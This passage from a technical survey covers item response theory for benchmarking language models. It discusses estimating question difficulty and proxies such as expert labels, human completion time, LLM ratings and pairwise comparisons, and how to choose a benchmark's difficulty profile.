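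For a question that no model solves, a lower limit on difficulty is more informative than a single estimate. If the difficulty were below about 3.7, 120 attempts by models of ability 0 would include at least one success more than 95% of the time. An evaluator who sees 120 failures can therefore report that the difficulty is probably above 3.7. The most probable value under the standard normal prior is 3.5, which is below that limit. Estimating the difficulty more precisely requires a stronger model that sometimes solves the question.

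### Checking the fit

Sun and colleagues explored the posterior distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a technique that moves step by step through plausible sets of values and records where it has been. They ran four separate chains, each with 1,000 warm-up steps and 1,000 recorded draws, and then made three checks:

- R-hat measures whether the chains agree, and is close to 1 when they do. The highest value on any benchmark was 1.02.
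- Successive draws resemble each other, so the researchers estimated how many independent draws they were worth. The lowest figure was 246, for the 2025 AIME.
- Divergent transitions are steps at which the numerical calculation breaks down. There were none.

Passing all three checks means that the software explored the posterior properly, but not that the 1PL formula describes the answers well. The formula can still be badly wrong for some questions, so testing it requires comparing predicted and observed successes question by question.

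The study also tested whether the difficulties depended on any one model. For each of the 21 benchmarks without agents, the researchers re-estimated the difficulties 12 times, leaving out a different model each time, and correlated the results with the originals. The correlations averaged 0.993 for the difficulty values and 0.990 for their rank order. The lowest were about 0.91, on a test that asks models to put three objects in order.

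Leaving out one model is a mild test, since each refit shares 11 of its 12 models with the original. Zhang and colleagues tested their graph-based difficulty scores more severely. When they removed 15 of their 30 models at random, the rank correlation with the full results averaged 0.94. When they used only the proprietary models, it was just 0.78. A dozen models can probably rank questions dependably for similar models, but the leave-one-out result doesn't guarantee that the ranking will hold for a new generation. Comparing scores from two separate groups of models would be a better test, if the budget allows.

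### Whether to estimate discrimination

To decide whether each question needed its own discrimination parameter, Sun and colleagues compared the 1PL and 2PL models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs fit against complexity:

BIC = number of parameters × log(number of observations) − 2 × log-likelihood

The 1PL model had the lower BIC (lower is better) on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, which the researchers took as support for using it throughout.

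The 1PL model may have won partly because there were too few answers per question to measure discrimination, even if the questions do differ in it. Three of the four exceptions, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25, are among the four benchmarks with 32 attempts per question. On AIME26, the other benchmark with 32 attempts, the 1PL model led by only 4 points. On every benchmark with four attempts or fewer, it led by at least 188. With 12 models and 500 questions, there are 6,000 model–question pairs. If each counts as one observation, an extra discrimination parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 4.35 to justify its inclusion. A handful of answers per question rarely provides that much evidence.

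The researchers kept the 1PL model for the four exceptions too, because the 2PL fits had sampling problems. On Gaokao2023en, a set of Chinese college entrance problems in English, 983 of the 4,000 draws were divergent. The decision was much closer on AIME24, where only 2 draws were divergent and R-hat was 1.04.

Discrimination is hard to estimate from a small sample of models. If every model above some ability solves a question and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Such clean splits are common with a dozen models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that discrimination estimates are especially fragile when questions far outnumber models. To keep its 2PL fit stable, it drops questions on which every model got the same result and penalises extreme parameter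 values.

Very low discrimination also makes the difficulty estimate unstable. Software often models the log-odds of success as slope × ability + intercept, so difficulty equals −intercept / slope. With an intercept of −1, a slope of 1 gives a difficulty of 1, a slope of 0.1 gives 10, and a slope of 0.05 gives 20. An error of 0.05 in a nearly flat slope can therefore move a question by 10 logits. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* found slopes of exactly zero for 58 of MMLU's 100 college mathematics questions, even with data from more than 6,500 model entries, so those questions have no difficulty in the 2PL sense.

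Even with more models, the extra parameters are not always worthwhile. Truong and colleagues had 172 models, but the 2PL and 3PL predicted held-out answers no better than the 1PL, which they attributed to having too few test-takers. Including discrimination also raises the question of what the scores should mean. *Position* (2025) notes that two models with the same accuracy can then receive different abilities, because some questions count for more than others.

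The 1PL model is the sensible default for an evaluator who has about a dozen models and mainly wants a difficulty profile. Its errors are easier to understand than those of a 2PL fit in which a few flat questions have difficulties of 20. With hundreds of varied models, 1PL and 2PL fits are worth comparing on each benchmark.

Multidimensional models give each test-taker several abilities, such as algebra and reading, instead of one. Sun and colleagues fitted versions with two and three abilities to 15 of the smaller benchmarks, and only 2 of the 30 fits had an R-hat, a measure of agreement between separate chains, below the usual limit of 1.05. This is weak evidence that one ability is enough. Swapping two abilities or reversing the sign of one, along with the matching weights, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Unless the analyst adds constraints, separate chains can therefore settle on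 different but equivalent solutions, which raises R-hat.

Other data suggest that a single scale suits some subjects better than others. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* measured how strongly the answers to different questions vary together. The main pattern of shared variation was 12.7 times as strong as the next one in high school psychology, but only 1.7 times as strong in abstract algebra. When Truong and colleagues gave each model a separate ability for each dataset, a measure of how well the fit separated right from wrong answers rose from 0.83 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This modest gain requires only one scale per benchmark.

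### Other ways to estimate difficulty

Zhou and colleagues estimate four parameters per question with two neural networks, a method they call PSN-IRT. One network turns a model's identity into an ability, and the other a question's identity into a difficulty, a discrimination, a guessing floor and a ceiling. A formula combines these into the probability that the model answers the question correctly, and training adjusts both networks until they predict the recorded answers well. On held-out answers, the method's predictions were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the best conventional four-parameter fit.

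The extra parameters seem to add little to PSN-IRT's accuracy. Deep-IRT, an earlier neural method that builds on the one-parameter model, was right 79.7% of the time on the same data. PSN-IRT's networks receive only a label for each question, not its text, so they estimate a question's four parameters from at most 12 right-or-wrong answers. When the researchers retrained the system on random subsets of the questions, the new difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.90 for a 30% subset, 0.74 for 50% and 0.95 for 70%. More data should not make the estimates worse, so the dip at 50% suggests that they vary noticeably between training runs.

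The graph method of Zhang and colleagues scores models and questions in rounds, without using curves. In each round, it splits each model's competency score equally among the questions the model failed, and each question's difficulty score equally among the models that solved it. A failure by a model that seldom fails therefore adds more to a question's difficulty score. On one question that 15 models failed, GPT-4o's failure contributed 33% of the difficulty score, and the seven weakest models' failures together contributed 19%.

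On the 70 pairs judged by humans, the graph method agreed with the human judgments 90% of the time, compared with 63% for a count of the models that failed each question and 50% for the 1PL model. On complete data, the 1PL model must put questions in the same order as that count, so the 13-point gap between them must come from the handling of ties or from an imprecise fit. The 50% is therefore weak evidence about IRT in general. It is fairer to compare the graph method with the count, and the graph method still does better on these pairs.

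The graph method has two drawbacks for reshaping a question pool. Its scores do not translate into a chance of success, so an evaluator cannot use them to work out how much information a question gives about a particular model. It also rewards success on rarely solved questions so strongly that Qwen2-0.5B, with 20% accuracy, ranked above a larger DeepSeek model with 30%. Qwen2-0.5B had solved 5.5% of the hard questions and the DeepSeek model 2.4%. Several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some of that difference may come from lucky guesses.

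Another way to get more from a few models is to record the probability that each assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question, when the system reports it. The fractional-response method in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, from November 2026, treats the probability of the correct option as a partial success and fits it together with ordinary right-or-wrong answers. In simulations with 100 models that gave right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 that gave probabilities reduced the error in question parameters slightly more than adding another 100 that gave right-or-wrong answers.

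The simulations assume that a model's stated probability equals its average rate of success, but this did not hold in the MMLU data. For the 22 models with both probabilities and accuracies recorded, the probabilities were systematically lower, which made the models look weaker. The method also does not suit models that reason at length before answering, since they may have no direct probability for each option. This excludes many of the models most needed for calibrating hard benchmarks.

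Truong and colleagues use the text of the questions to reduce the number of answers needed. A language model converts each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula converts the list into a difficulty. Fitting adjusts the weights in that one formula instead of a separate difficulty for every question. They call this amortised calibration, because later questions reuse work already done. Across 22 datasets, these fits predicted right and wrong answers about as well as conventional ones. That result is an average over thousands of questions, so it can hide large errors on individual questions.

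### Placing a new question on an existing scale

Once a benchmark has a difficulty scale, an evaluator can add a question without refitting the rest. The evaluator runs the models from the original calibration on the new question and keeps their abilities fixed at the earlier estimates, so the question's difficulty is the only unknown. Sun and colleagues choose the difficulty that maximises the log-likelihood of the new answers.

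Suppose three models with abilities −1, 0.5 and 2 each attempt a question 10 times and succeed 1, 4 and 8 times. The best-fitting difficulty is the one at which the expected total number of successes equals the observed total of 13.

| Ability | Observed successes | Expected if difficulty is 0 | Expected if difficulty is 1 | Expected if difficulty is 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
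| 0.5 | 4 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Total | 13 | 17.7 | 12.3 | 13.0 |

A difficulty of 0 predicts too many successes and a difficulty of 1 slightly too few. The predicted and observed totals match at a difficulty of about 0.87. The three models contribute information of 1.2, 2.4 and 1.8, and the model whose ability is closest to the question's difficulty contributes the most. The total information is 5.4, so the standard error is 1/√5.4, or about 0.43 logits.

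A 95% interval therefore runs from about 0 to 1.7, which is too wide for an evaluator who wants to fill a narrow gap in the difficulty profile. Forty attempts per model would halve the standard error. But the calculation treats the models' abilities as exact, and more attempts would not correct errors in them. If all three abilities are 0.3 logits too high, the estimated difficulty will also be 0.3 too high.

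The formula that Sun and colleagues use for new questions has no prior on difficulty, although their original fit had one. With the standard normal prior, the 13 successes in the example would give a difficulty of 0.73 instead of 0.87. The mismatch shrinks with more answers but still matters at the extremes. A new question that almost every model fails would be rated harder than an old question with identical results, and one that every model fails would have no finite estimate. Using the same prior for old and new questions removes the inconsistency.

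An evaluator should also check the estimate against each model's results. If the weakest model had succeeded 8 times, the middle one 4 times and the strongest once, the total would still be 13. The 1PL model would still give a difficulty of 0.87 and a standard error of 0.43, even though it predicts about 1 success for the weakest model and 8 for the strongest. Such a question may have a wrong answer key or mislead only capable models, so the evaluator should investigate it before adding it to the pool.

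## Estimating difficulty before many models have answered

Fitting an IRT model requires answers from a dozen or more language models, which a newly drafted question doesn't have. Running that many models on every draft is wasteful if the writer will discard most of the drafts. Evaluators use cheaper substitutes, such as expert labels, the time a skilled person needs to answer, a language model's difficulty rating, or a prediction from the question's text. Researchers have tested most of these against people's exam results, but a method that predicts difficulty for people can fail to predict it for language models.

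### Expert labels

An expert label records how hard a specialist expects a question to be, or the school grade it belongs to. Labelling takes specialists' time unless the source already supplies the label, as it often does with grade levels. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared such labels with difficulties from a 1PL fit to public leaderboard results for more than 4,300 models on each of six benchmarks. ARC's 1,170 school science questions had grade levels, expert ratings from 1 to 3 and two scales of cognitive demand, all of which correlated only weakly with difficulty for the models. On MMLU-Pro, most of the human measures were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with that difficulty.

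Simple counts are unreliable too. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. For answer length, the correlation was 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. Counting steps may therefore predict difficulty well for school arithmetic but no better than chance for competition problems.

Noise in the model-based difficulties is unlikely to explain these low correlations, since each estimate draws on thousands of models. The difficulties also predicted how newer models would do. When Kordi and colleagues tested the Qwen3 family, which they had left out of the fit, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

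### The time a skilled person needs

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its measure of difficulty. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed people with relevant expertise on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours. It then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log₂(horizon) − log₂(human time))))

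This is the 2PL formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, except that the slope is a property of the model instead of the question. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length succeeds on 80% of tasks that take about 12 minutes, 77% of 15-minute tasks, and 23% of four-hour tasks.

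The logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average model success, a correlation of about 0.91. The correlation was this high partly because task lengths varied so widely. If a pool's task lengths had only a quarter of that spread on the logarithmic scale, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.48. Human time is therefore more useful for separating tasks that take minutes from tasks that take days than for ranking exam questions of similar length.

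Human completion time is also the most expensive substitute. METR's data came from more than 800 timed attempts totalling about 2,500 hours. Completion time reflects the amount of work as well as its difficulty, so a long but routine task may be easier for a model than its human time suggests.

The method becomes unreliable when a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, because its horizon then lies beyond the data. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and a model succeeds on 80% of them. Its horizon would be about 21 hours with a slope of 1.0 and about 40 hours with a slope of 0.6, and the data may fit both slopes almost equally well. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR called the measurement extremely noisy because its task suite was nearly saturated. For such a model, a lower bound on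 the horizon is more trustworthy than the central estimate.

### A language model's direct rating

The method that takes the least compute is to ask a language model to rate each question's difficulty, using one call per question. Several recent studies compared such ratings with real students' results.

| Exam | Questions rated | Raters | Rank correlation with difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|
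| ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam | 1,031 | 10 models | 0.37 for the best |
| Four exams: US medical licensing, Cambridge English reading, SAT reading and writing, SAT maths | 4,183 | 21 models | 0.28 on average, 0.44 for the best |
| US college admission test, reading and writing | 217 | 9 GPT models | 0.60 for the best |
| Basic arithmetic, Indonesian undergraduates | 32 | 4 AI systems | 0.52 to 0.70 |
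| US licensing exams for doctors and physician assistants | 359 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 and 0.49 |

The ENEM results come from *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026). Every model rated the questions as too easy, OpenAI's o3 by about 3 points on a 10-point scale. Adding a constant to a model's ratings removes that bias but doesn't change its ranking of the questions. Without that correction, the best model's typical error was 1.40 points, compared with 1.19 for always guessing the average difficulty. The models were given English translations, with text descriptions replacing the figures in 38% of the questions, and these changes may account for some of the disagreement.

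Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked GPT models to label admission-test questions easy, medium or hard. Of the 65 hard questions in the test set, GPT-4.1 labelled 28 as hard, GPT-5.4 labelled three, and GPT-5 labelled none. The newer models ranked questions better than these counts suggest. At default settings, the rank correlation with actual difficulty was 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.50 for GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.60 with its randomness set to zero. GPT-5 rated harder questions somewhat higher, but it set the threshold between easy and medium far too high.

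The ratings are probably low because a capable model can easily answer questions that many students fail. La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues (2026), in *The “Easy Trap”*, gave 32 arithmetic questions to 770 Indonesian undergraduates and collected 640 ratings from four AI systems. Only 34% of the students correctly divided 100 by one half, and 50 was a common wrong answer. The systems rated its difficulty 12 out of 100 on average. They underestimated the difficulty of fraction questions in particular, apparently because schools teach fractions early and the procedure is short. The correlations are imprecise because there were only 32 questions. The highest, 0.70, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.84.

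The four-exam study, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), concludes that larger and more capable models are not reliably better raters, though the evidence differs by subject. On SAT maths, the correlation fell from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.25 for GPT-5. On the medical exam, it rose from 0.09 for GPT-3.5 to 0.19 for GPT-4o, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for GPT-5. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) later reported 0.44 for Claude Opus 5 on 201 questions from the same medical set.

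Changing the prompt gives uneven results. Li and colleagues asked models to rate questions from the viewpoint of a weak, average or strong student. Single roles helped in some cases and hurt in others, but averaging GPT-5's ratings over the three roles and the plain prompt raised its mean correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), Claude Opus 5 studied hundreds of questions with known difficulties and wrote guidance for other raters. With the guidance, twelve models used more of the rating scale but did not consistently rank the questions better.

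### Comparing two questions at a time

A rater can judge which of two questions is harder without knowing how well the students did. RefineLab, an editing system by Luo and colleagues, rates the questions it generates with the same Elo comparisons it uses for existing ones.

Suppose a new question starts at 1500 and a language model compares it with a reference question rated 1600. With a scale of 400, the expected probability that the model will judge the new question harder is

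1 / (1 + 10^((1600 − 1500) / 400)) = 0.36

The rating then changes by K × (result − expected), where the result is 1 if the model judges the new question harder and 0 if it judges it easier. RefineLab sets K to 64. A result of 1 raises the new question's rating by 64 × (1 − 0.36), or about 41 points, to 1541, and a result of 0 lowers it by 64 × 0.36, or about 23 points, to 1477. After more comparisons, RefineLab keeps the question only if its rating is in the intended difficulty band.

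Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. If the new question beats the 1600-rated reference and then loses to another reference rated 1600, it finishes at 1514. If it loses first and then wins, it finishes at 1520. Both ratings are close to the arbitrary starting point of 1500, although one win and one loss suggest a difficulty near 1600. With K fixed at 64, the rating also keeps fluctuating however many comparisons are made. If the judge's choices vary as the formula predicts, the standard deviation is about 76 points for a question compared repeatedly with references at its own level, so a question near a cut-off could change bands by chance.

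The Bradley–Terry model avoids the first two problems by fitting all the comparisons at once. Each question gets a score, and the probability that the judge picks question i as harder than question j is

exp(score of i) / (exp(score of i) + exp(score of j))

The Bradley–Terry model is the 1PL formula with a second question in place of the test-taker. If a question has one win and one loss against references rated 1600, its best-fitting score is equivalent to 1600, whichever result came first. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks models on questions about scientific literature, uses Bradley–Terry instead of ordinary Elo updates because Elo ratings depend on the order of comparisons.

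*Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Each judge made 33,768 comparisons among 1,876 algebra problems from Omni-Math, a set of olympiad-level mathematics, with each problem appearing in 36. The scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.82 with the dataset's difficulty labels. GPT-4o assigned the labels where no expert rating was available, so part of the agreement is between language models. The correlation with people's actual results was lower, at about 0.5 on 787 Cambridge reading questions, and 0.24 and 0.44 on 34 questions from an Indian entrance exam.

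Random errors by the judge matter little. When Ballon and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the correlation with the original scores fell by less than 6%. But a judge that always underrates the difficulty of fraction questions repeats that error in every comparison that includes one, so more comparisons will not correct it.

Bradley–Terry scores also need converting before an evaluator can place them on an IRT scale. A one-unit difference reflects how consistently the judge rates one question as harder, not how much more often models fail it. For the full Omni-Math algebra set, the scores spanned roughly one to one and a half units. When the researchers compared only 50 of the easiest and 50 of the hardest problems, the group averages were about six units apart. Evaluators could convert the scores using reference questions with known IRT difficulties.

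Asking a model to compare medical questions in pairs ranked their difficulty better than asking the same model to rate each question directly. Xiong and colleagues asked six openly available models about every pair twice, once in each order, and counted contradictory answers as a tie. Rankings from the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, had correlations of 0.42 and 0.44 with difficulty for examinees on the two exams, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for its direct ratings. With ten to fifteen comparisons per question, most judges reached about 95% of the correlation they achieved with forty. More comparisons did not help a poor judge such as Gemma 3 27B, whose correlation stayed near 0.06 on the physician assistant exam.

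If each question appears in 12 comparisons, a pool of 1,000 questions needs 6,000 pairs, or 12,000 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. Running 12 models four times on every question would take 48,000 full answers. Comparisons need fewer calls, but they give only a coarse ordering. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), four models picked the harder of two school maths problems 64% to 69% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was right on 80% of pairs whose IRT difficulties differed by more than 1, but on only 57% when the difference was between 0.1 and 0.5. Comparisons can therefore help to separate easy questions from hard ones, but they cannot reliably identify questions to fill a narrow gap in a difficulty profile.

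### Prediction from text and activations

A statistical model can learn to predict difficulty from the wording of questions whose difficulty is already known. It takes almost no compute to run, but a new benchmark may not have such questions to train it on. These models have predicted difficulty poorly on medical exams. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 12,038 questions that reached a correlation of only 0.32. In a 2024 competition on 667 questions, the best of 43 entries reached 0.25. Exam-writing rules forbid padding, needlessly complicated wording and accidental clues, which removes many of the surface features that might reveal difficulty.

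Question difficulty is easier to predict on other exams. ConvBERT, a small text model that Wang and colleagues trained on about 1,000 labelled questions, reached 0.63 on the admission test, slightly above GPT-4.1's best result. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* describes a study of 5,170 maths and reading questions for children from kindergarten to fifth grade, in which a language model rated each question on features chosen by experts. A statistical model that combined those ratings reached correlations of up to 0.87. The questions covered six school years, and a high correlation is easier to reach when difficulty varies widely, as it also does across METR's tasks.

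Weak predictions can also make a pool look bunched at medium difficulty. A model trained to minimise its errors predicts values close to the average when its inputs contain little information about difficulty. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.45 with the true difficulties, their standard deviation will be only about 45% of the true one. A plot of the predictions would show most questions near medium difficulty and almost none that are very easy or very hard, even in a well-spread pool.

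A language model's answer probabilities also carry information about difficulty that its written output does not. Xiong and colleagues recorded the probability that a model assigned to each question's correct option. The best model's probabilities had correlations of 0.33 and 0.39 with difficulty for examinees on the two exams, whereas whether a model answered correctly had a correlation of 0.27 at best. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, estimate difficulty for models instead. They score how plausible each candidate answer is and compute the entropy of the scores. Four equally plausible answers give 2 bits, the maximum for four options, while one answer at 97% and three at 1% give about 0.24 bits.

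A probe is a simple formula, trained on labelled questions, that estimates a quantity, such as difficulty, from the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A research summary by stansApprentice, in *Research*, describes probes on 60 models, using maths and coding problems. The probes predicted human difficulty labels well, and did so better in larger models. They were less accurate at predicting difficulty derived from models' own performance, and model size helped little. Probes also need access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

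### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

A rater can misjudge which questions people find hard, as the systems did with fractions. An evaluator can also wrongly assume that questions hard for people are hard for models, in which case even a perfect forecast of students' results would give the wrong difficulty profile for models.

Li and colleagues compared difficulty for language models with difficulty for students by fitting a 1PL model to the answers of their 21 language models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 on the medical exam, about 0.30 on both reading tests and 0.39 on SAT maths. On the medical exam, at least 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for people, so part of the low correlation is a ceiling effect.

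Other evidence suggests more agreement between people and models. People's judgments usually matched the model-based difficulties of Zhang and colleagues, and the time people took on METR's tasks correlated closely with model success. These findings are compatible with the exam results if people and models agree about large differences in difficulty but disagree about small ones. Benchmark questions written for one level of expertise probably differ only slightly in difficulty more often than METR's tasks do.

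The two errors compound. If a rater's scores correlate at 0.45 with difficulty for people, and difficulty for people correlates at 0.30 with difficulty for models, then the rater's scores correlate at only about 0.14 with difficulty for models, provided the two kinds of error are unrelated.

Few studies test raters directly against models' failures. Ballon and colleagues' comparison scores correlated at 0.22 to 0.24 with whether a model got each Omni-Math problem wrong. Because each answer is only right or wrong and o3 failed about one problem in six, even a perfect ordering would reach only about 0.67 for o3 if the scores followed a bell curve. Li and colleagues checked whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to questions they got wrong. When one failed and one solved question were picked at random, the failed one had the higher rating 56% of the time on average and 67% of the time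 for GPT-5, compared with 50% by chance. But the prompts asked about difficulty for students, so this is not a fair test of whether models can predict their own failures.

An evaluator can measure a rater's usefulness by running a dozen models on a random sample of the new questions and correlating the ratings with the measured difficulties. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 logit, a rating with a correlation of 0.45 leaves an uncertainty of 0.89 logits about each question, and one with a correlation of 0.80 leaves 0.60. In the idealised case from the previous section, one attempt by each of 12 models measured a medium-difficulty question to within 0.74 logits without any rating. Most ratings tested so far are therefore good enough to decide which drafts to try first, but not to assign a question its final place in the pool.

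## Choosing the difficulty profile a benchmark should have

The best difficulty profile depends on what people will use the scores for. A pool that ranks today's strongest models precisely may be useless for tracking progress over several years, and neither purpose requires questions that resemble everyday use. For this reason, Luo and colleagues make the target profile adjustable. Their default of 40% medium and 60% hard questions suits a stress test, but they note that diagnosing a language learner's progress needs a different mix.

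### Pass marks and close rankings

Some evaluations end in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model is good enough to deploy. In *A Theory of Test Scores*, Lord (1952) worked out which questions best separate people just above a pass mark from those just below it. To measure this separation, he divided the rate at which the expected score rises with ability by the standard deviation of scores at that ability. Under the 1PL model, this ratio is the square root of the information.

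Lord proved that the ratio is highest when all the questions are equally difficult and a person exactly at the pass mark has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. He assumed that nobody can guess the answers and that all the questions correlate equally with ability, though he expected the result to hold more widely.

The result contradicts common advice of the time, which was that if 30% of applicants are to pass, the examiner should use questions that 30% of them can answer. Lord's counterexample is a single scholarship for the best of 100 candidates. The examiner should choose questions that the two best candidates answer correctly about half the time. The other 98 might answer nearly half of them or none, depending on how far behind they are, so the proportion correct in the whole group is a poor guide. Likewise, a designer who wants to identify the best two of 50 models should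 not choose questions just because 4% of the models solve them.

Suppose a benchmark is meant to pass models with an ability of at least 0, the passing score is 50%, and a model's true ability is 0.5. On 100 questions of difficulty 0, the model's expected score is 62%, and it fails about 0.5% of the time. On 100 questions divided equally among difficulties −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, its expected score is 55%, and it fails about 4% of the time.

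Bunched questions are also better for ranking models of similar strength, provided they are bunched at the models' own level. Suppose the models have abilities between 2 and 4. With 100 questions of difficulty 3, the standard error is 0.20 logits in the middle of that range and 0.23 at its ends. Because the range is so narrow, using 50 questions at 2 and 50 at 4 instead raises the error for every model, to 0.23 in the middle and 0.24 at the ends.

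Even with a pool perfectly matched to their ability, two models 0.1 logits apart must each answer about 3,200 questions before the difference between them is twice its standard error. A leaderboard with many nearly equal models at the top therefore needs more questions at that level, and changing the difficulty profile can't replace them.

For multiple-choice questions, the best difficulty is lower. With four options, the midpoint between chance and a perfect score is 62.5%. Lord's *The Relation of the Reliability of Multiple-Choice Tests* (1952) found that tests were most reliable when the questions were somewhat easier than this midpoint and varied little in difficulty. This agrees with the 68% given earlier for the three-parameter model.

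### Peaked and spread pools

Testers call a test peaked when its questions all have about the same difficulty. Lord found that a peaked test could discriminate best for nearly everyone, not only for people whose ability matches that difficulty. He calculated the discriminating power of five hypothetical 100-question tests that differed only in how widely their difficulties were spread. He assumed that ability in the group followed a bell curve and that the abilities underlying any two questions had a correlation of 0.20.

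The test made up only of questions that half the group could answer was the most discriminating for everyone within 2.5 standard deviations of the average, or about 99% of the group. Lord concluded that many tests of his day would improve with a narrower range of difficulty. He reported that Cronbach and Warrington had independently reached similar conclusions for multiple-choice tests, though he also cited two authors who disagreed.

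These calculations apply to groups whose members are fairly similar in ability. Lord warned that when questions correlate more strongly with each other, a peaked test becomes worse at distinguishing among the strongest test-takers and among the weakest. A wide range of ability produces such correlations, because strong test-takers then pass most questions and weak ones fail most.

The next table gives the standard error of ability, in logits, for three pools of 100 questions under the 1PL model.

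| Model's ability | All 100 at difficulty 0 | 20 each at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 | 20 each at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 1.34 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The peaked pool measures abilities within about 2.1 logits of its centre more precisely than the symmetrical spread pool does. This matches Lord's limit of 2.5 standard deviations, because one standard deviation of ability in his group is about 0.85 logits. But if the abilities of a set of AI models had a standard deviation of 2 logits, nearly a third of the models would fall outside that range. A spread benchmark can therefore be the better choice for models of very different sizes, even though a peaked exam is better for a class of students.

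Steeper questions narrow the range over which the peaked pool is better. If every question had a discrimination of 2 instead of 1, that range would extend only about 1.45 logits from the pool's centre. But *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight of its benchmarks, and its discrimination estimates varied about tenfold within each one. The table therefore shows only the general shape of the trade-off, and a designer with reliable discrimination estimates should add up the information of the actual questions.

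Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, presents peaked tests much less favourably than Lord does. In his example of 50 highly discriminating questions, the standard error was about 0.12 at the peak and more than 0.50 at an ability 1.8 standard deviations higher. When he simulated people at that higher level, the test overestimated their average ability by half a standard deviation.

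The two accounts are compatible. Weiss used steeper questions and compared the peaked test with one that adapts to each person, while Lord compared the peaked test with other fixed tests, which must spread the same number of questions across all ability levels.

### Tracking progress and mirroring real use

A benchmark meant to last for years has to measure models that don't exist yet, so the designer should spread the questions mostly toward higher difficulties. In the table, the pool with difficulties from 0 to 4 is more precise than the symmetrical one at every listed ability from 0 to 5, because it has no questions at levels that new models have already passed. It is almost useless for a model at −4, but that matters only if someone also wants to evaluate small or old models.

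The designer must guess how fast models will improve. If the questions are too hard, scores stay near zero until models catch up. Spreading the questions across a range of difficulties limits the damage from guessing too high or too low. It also helps researchers follow a single model through training, because the score would miss an improvement limited to difficulty levels that no question covers.

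An evaluator who wants to know how often a model will succeed in practice should match the benchmark's difficulty profile to the tasks that users bring. Suppose 70% of those tasks have difficulty −1, 20% have difficulty 1 and 10% have difficulty 3. A model of ability 2 will succeed on 84% of them. On a benchmark with equal numbers of the three kinds, it would score only 65%, because the benchmark has a larger share of the harder tasks than users bring.

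A benchmark that matches the mix of tasks users bring may be nearly saturated from the start. If most of those tasks are easy for current models, a score of 97% is accurate, and two models that both score 97% are about equally useful for that mix. Adding hard questions would separate the models, but the score would no longer estimate the success rate users can expect.

Weighting tasks by how often they occur is not enough if the evaluator cares about some failures more than others, because failing a rare, difficult task may matter more than failing many routine ones. Reporting success at each difficulty level lets readers apply their own weights, provided each level has enough questions for a precise estimate.

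### Giving each model different questions

An adaptive test avoids much of the trade-off by choosing questions based on the test-taker's earlier answers. Weiss traces the idea to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905. In Weiss's illustration, a pool has 210 questions, ten at each of 21 age levels. The examiner starts a bright eight-year-old at the nine-year level, moves down until the child gets all ten questions at a level right, and then moves up until the child gets none right. The child takes 60 questions and skips 50 easier ones and 100 harder ones.

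Modern adaptive tests estimate ability after each answer, then pick the question that gives the most information at that estimate. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, about ten questions chosen this way were enough to recover a model's full score on several safety benchmarks, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%.

The pool behind an adaptive test still needs enough questions at every level where models may fall. Its difficulties will therefore usually be spread widely and fairly evenly, although each model answers questions from only a narrow part of that range. If every question in the pool has difficulty 0, the test has no suitable question for a model at ability 5.

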